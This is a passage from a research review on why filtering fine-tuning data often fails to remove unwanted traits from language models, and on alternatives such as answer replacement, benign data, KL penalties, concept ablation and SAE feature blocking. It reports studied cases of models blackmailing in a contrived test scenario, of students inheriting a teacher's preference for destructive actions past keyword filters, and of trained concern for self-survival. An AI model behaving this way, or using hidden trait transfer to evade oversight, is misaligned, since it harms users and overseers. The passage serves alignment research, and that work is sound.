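Rosser and Lee's failures with SFT data closely resemble results from Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team writes that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, and investigates why. The team had good reason to think SFT was the right place to intervene. In a companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind describes two Gemini models that had only pretraining and SFT. In tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, they behaved much like the finished models, which also go through reinforcement learning (training on rewards). If a model learns an unwanted behaviour during SFT, deleting the answers that display it should remove the behaviour.

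### Seven explanations

The team lists seven ways a trait could survive filtering. In the table, the teacher is the model that wrote the training answers, and the student is the model trained on them.

| Explanation | How the trait survives | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones | The trait depends mostly on answers to closely related prompts |
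| Subliminal learning | The teacher's answers carry the trait whatever they are about | The trait passes mainly between models that began with the same weights |
| Persona known from pretraining | Some examples tell the student that it is Gemini, so it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Gemini's peculiar traits come and go together |
| Persona inferred from SFT data | The remaining answers still fit an assistant that has the trait | The trait grows steadily with the teacher's share of the answers |
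| Gaps in the prompts | No training prompt resembles the test, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining | The trait depends on the prompts and the pretrained model, whoever the teacher is |
| Misleading prompts | A dataset full of, say, trick questions teaches odd lessons even if every answer is perfect | New prompts remove the trait, even with the same teacher |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data at all would produce an assistant with the trait | The trait survives new prompts and new answers |

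Changing the prompts and the answers separately can rule out several of these explanations. If the same student, trained on the same prompts, shows a trait with one teacher's answers but not with another's, the answers must be responsible. That would leave mild examples, subliminal learning and the two persona explanations.

### Swapping the teacher

The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the SFT data for Olmo 3. They made four datasets with these prompts. One kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written, and the other three each had new answers from one model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

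They tested for three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after its normal SFT and Olmo 3 does not:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is measured in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it.
- Negative emotion is graded from 0 to 10 as the user tells the model again and again that it is wrong.

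Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Flash learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from the original Olmo answers. When Flash learned from Kimi's and GLM's answers, its scores broadly followed the teacher's. These two traits therefore come largely from the answers. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it. The team did not establish whether Gemini's usual prompts leave a gap or include exchanges that teach frustration.

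Teachers scored consistently higher than their students on date confusion, while students scored higher on blackmail, so the students did not simply copy their teachers. The blackmail result is harder to interpret because Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity and may not have been capable enough to take it. The version of Flash trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions, but it was also the least likely to use blackmail when it did notice.

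#### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

Next, the team mixed answers from Gemini and Olmo in different proportions, randomly choosing which model's answer to use for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and fewer Gemini answers seemed to be enough to produce the behaviour.

Then they chose prompts by content, taking 734 for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date and 540 for which either answer involved role-play. The pattern below held for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

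| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Replacing the answers to 5 to 10% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The team says adjacent behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap. If the student is trained on no answers about dates, it infers how the assistant would treat a date from the assistant's other answers, whereas replacement answers give it examples to follow.

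None of the other groups of prompts affected date confusion more than their size would suggest, but almost all of them had a disproportionate effect on blackmail. Blackmail increased when the dataset used Gemini's answers for just 89 safety-related prompts, which Gemini or Olmo had refused, and Olmo's answers for the rest. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it slips easily into playing a role, and many kinds of answer could pass on that tendency. A filter that looked for blackmail would miss most of those answers.

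These results rule out that date confusion and blackmail were set in pretraining, and they make the prompts an unlikely cause. They are also evidence against a single "Gemini" persona, since the three traits did not change together. Mild examples and a persona inferred from the SFT data both remain possible explanations. The smooth rise in date confusion slightly favours the inferred persona, but many mild examples could also produce it. The team calls the results preliminary, and small differences between single training runs could be due to chance.

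### Why removal tests can miss a cause

A removal test works well if a behaviour depends on a few examples. It fails if any large enough part of the data is sufficient. Suppose $k$ examples push a model towards a trait, and the rate of the trait levels off as $k$ grows:

$$r(k) = 1 - e^{-k/500}$$

With 3,000 such examples, the rate is 99.8%. Deleting half of them leaves it at 95%, and deleting 90% leaves it at 45%. A filter would have to find 98% of them to bring the rate down to 10%. A developer who deleted 1,000 and saw no change might conclude that those examples were harmless, although any 1,000 of the 3,000 would produce a rate of 86% on their own.

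Influence scores have the same weakness, because they estimate the slope of this curve at its current point. The slope at 3,000 examples is about 400 times smaller than at zero. The scores could still rank the right examples highest, but noise would easily hide such small differences.

Replacement can succeed here with far fewer changes. If each new answer pushes against the trait as hard as the old one pushed towards it, as in Goodfire's swapped preference pairs, replacing half of the 3,000 answers cancels the push completely. The DeepMind team points out that replacement is also a better test because it keeps the prompts the same, and because the dataset stays the same size, so the student does not overfit to a small remainder.

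*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* reports an early sign of this problem in image models. It describes removing the 10,000 images most responsible for a concept and retraining the model. After retraining, the concept was in the same place in the network, and a probe could still read it from about as few units. The experiment tested how the concept was represented, not a behaviour, but it suggests that a model can learn a concept from many different sets of examples.

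### When the subject of a text is a poor guide

Subliminal learning is the extreme case of training data passing on a trait that a filter can't detect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers, such as "654, 823, 571". The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student is never given the instruction, but often ends up naming the owl as its favourite animal. Sorting this data by subject would produce only groups of numbers, with no group about owls to filter out.

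Researchers disagree about how this happens. One proposal is that raising the probability of "owl" inside a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, which then turn up more often in the teacher's lists. Another is that the effect comes from a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have continued the list differently.

The training method strongly affects whether a student picks up a teacher's preference. When Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter named it 87% of the time. Most studies of emergent misalignment train low-rank adapters, so their results may be more exposed to such hidden effects than results from full fine-tuning.

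Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. The DeepMind team relies on this conclusion when it treats its results as evidence against subliminal learning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely main cause of Gemini's date confusion, but the experiment doesn't exclude it.

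More serious traits can also survive filtering. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from the action records of a teacher model that preferred destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the visible cases. The researchers then had a language model check the remaining 1,200 records, and it removed one. The average transfer over three training runs was 41.8% with the extra check and 35.5% without it. The increase means little because chance affects these runs so much. Deleting that one record moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%. Deliberately poisoned data can also survive dataset filters.

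#### Villains in web pages and in answers

The web documents that Vetter and colleagues retrieved with persona features show the opposite mismatch, in which text about villains did little harm. To turn the documents into training data, the researchers had a language model write a matching user prompt for each one, then kept the 1,000 pairs that scored highest for misalignment. In one version, GPT-4o-mini tidied the human text but kept its content and tone. In the other, it wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration.

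| Training data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied human documents | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic pairs from those documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.96% | Similar to the row above |

The subject still mattered, since pairs based on villainous documents caused more misalignment than pairs based on random ones. But the human documents did not reliably produce coherent misalignment in any of the three models that Vetter and colleagues tested. Training on raw documents still made 21 of the 23 targeted features more active, so a rise in a persona feature is not enough to predict bad behaviour.

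The misalignment rates exaggerate the contrast, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the rates for Gemma 3 are about 6.7% for the human documents and 11.5% for the synthetic pairs. Vetter and colleagues also can't tell whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing. They suggest that a model has already learned about the villain in pretraining, and that the synthetic pairs train it to associate him with the assistant's role. If so, a filter should treat a villain in a story differently from an assistant who answers like one, although both may activate the same SAE feature and fall into the same concept group.

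Even a trivial sentence in the training data can change what a model learns. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions outside maths. When every training solution also contained the sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems", it boxed 62.5%. They have no explanation for this, and it is hard to see how anyone designing a filter could have predicted it.

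### Why knowledge is easier to filter out

Filtering has worked better when it targets knowledge and is applied to pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models at Anthropic from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for general knowledge, code, prose and ordinary science did not drop significantly.

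Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at labelling synthetic test documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents that a smaller model had flagged, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a much larger effect with medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and removed either whole documents or individual tokens from the training data. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models did little better than guessing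 on two sets of medical exam questions and had no noticeable losses outside biology and medicine.

Their method is related to concept-level filtering. They picked 600 medical features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, used them to label tokens, and trained a small classifier on the labels to process the whole corpus. They chose the features by description, though, and did not estimate influence.

Filtering gets better results with facts, probably because a model can learn a fact only if somebody states it. A model that has never read a drug's dose can't work it out from unrelated text, and it has to learn each dose separately. A disposition takes much less information to learn, because fine-tuning only has to strengthen a persona the model already has. Almost any answer can help strengthen it through its tone, its caution or its willingness to go along with a request.

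But the cases compared differ in the stage of training as well as the target. The knowledge filters acted before the model had learned anything, whereas SFT filters act on a model already trained on internet text. Rathi and Radford cite a long line of work in which filtering pretraining data reduced toxicity, which is closer to a disposition than to a body of facts. So filtering too late may be part of the difficulty.

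Early filtering can make it harder to train a model to handle the filtered subject properly. Rathi and Radford cite studies that found this in models pretrained on less toxic data, but they saw no such problem with medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-removal model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They think this is because the model only has to distinguish text it has seen from text it hasn't. Toxic words also appear in harmless text, so a model can't identify toxic requests this way. They expect their results to extend to filtering against misalignment, but they did not test this.

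### Alternatives to removal

If deleting examples doesn't work, a developer can change the answers, add other data, or change the training process. But removal can stop the model learning the bad behaviour on its original subject, while most of the alternatives aim only to stop that behaviour from spreading. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues measured both effects in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with one run for each method and dataset. These are averages over the four datasets.

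| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 5% random benign data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
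| Steering towards evil during training | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

#### Replacing answers

The DeepMind results make replacement the obvious choice when a developer knows which situations bring out a trait and has a teacher model without it. Unlike deletion, replacement also preserves coverage of the subject. But the new teacher has traits of its own, and its answers may damage the student's abilities.

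De la Fuente and Conmy measured this damage with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals or for its own survival, using explanations rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself. Qwen kept more of its science ability when trained on its own rewrites, but GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the traits more strongly. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, mixing in ordinary instructions with the model's own answers recovered most of the lost ability and kept the intended behaviour. Adding this data only after the behaviour training restored the ability but weakened the behaviour. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not restore the ability.

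#### Adding benign data

Added data suits a developer who can't identify the bad examples, or a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on data it doesn't control. The selected data in the table came from a simple rule. For each benign example, Kaczér and colleagues compared its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$, with its loss under the aligned one, $L_{\text{al}}$:

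$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples with an unusually low $L_{\text{al}}$ from dominating. A high score means a misaligned model assigns the answer a low probability, so training on that answer should push against misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and the researchers left these out because training on them made the model less coherent.

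Selected benign data cut general misalignment by about 95%, but the model still gave bad legal or medical advice as often as before. To prevent both behaviours, a developer would also have to remove the bad examples. As described earlier, the benign data may also hide misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

#### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Another approach is to add a penalty to the loss when the model's outputs drift from those of the original:

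$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the word probabilities of the model in training, $\theta$, differ from those of the original, $\theta_0$. Penalising this difference requires no knowledge of the bad concept and no extra data, but it resists wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on an invented algebra task in which the symbols for addition, multiplication and other operations swap meanings. On the versions with swapped symbols, the model reached 30 to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model initially handled poorly. It seems best suited to tasks that need only small adjustments to what a model already does.

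Keeping a model close to its original weights does not always protect it, either. Feng and colleagues found that penalising weight changes strengthened subliminal learning. They think such constraints favour simple solutions, and that learning to "like cats" may be a simpler way to fit the number lists than memorising them.

#### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

A developer who knows the unwanted concept can also prevent the model from using it while it learns. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, find directions for misaligned concepts and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction $v$ of length 1, each activation $a$ becomes

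$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

The intervention stops after training, and the model then runs normally. On insecure code, this reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training for fewer steps did not achieve the same combination. The best directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways fine-tuning changed the activations. A person then read examples to decide which directions looked misaligned. SAE features worked less well on insecure code but better on two multiple-choice tasks.

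In those tasks, a misleading cue appeared in every training example, so a filter would have to delete the whole dataset. Ablation suits this situation if the concept has a direction that someone can find and recognise. When a developer has examples of good behaviour, kh4dien and colleagues expect those to work better against emergent misalignment.

Steering towards evil during training, which did very well in the table, seems to do the reverse. It adds the evil persona vector to the activations, so the model can fit the bad answers without learning to be evil. But it seriously harmed reinforcement learning on maths problems, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering but ended at 38% with the steering strength from the table.

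#### Blocking SAE features

Instead of deleting a direction, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise only harmful changes to it. They found 20 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that could cause misalignment when they steered the original model and reduce it when they steered a misaligned one. Let $z_k$ be the strength of feature $k$ during fine-tuning and $z_k^0$ its strength in the original model on the same text. The penalty is the average over tokens of

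$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\; z_k^0 - z_k)^2$$

where $K^+$ contains the features that misalignment strengthens and $K^-$ those it weakens. Everything else is free to change.

The researchers used bad financial advice to find the features, then reused them for six kinds of training data, including medical advice and vulnerable code. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4%. Penalising random features, or those whose activity had changed most, had little or only partial effect. In their comparison, blocking gave a better balance than output penalties, steering during or after training, and prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour during training. They did not compare it with adding benign data.

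Blocking suits short fine-tuning runs on a model with a good sparse autoencoder (SAE), especially when the developer has to keep all of the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. It also came back when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so it must have arisen through another route at or before that layer. They searched again and found more features there that could cause misalignment, and blocking those as well kept the rate lower.
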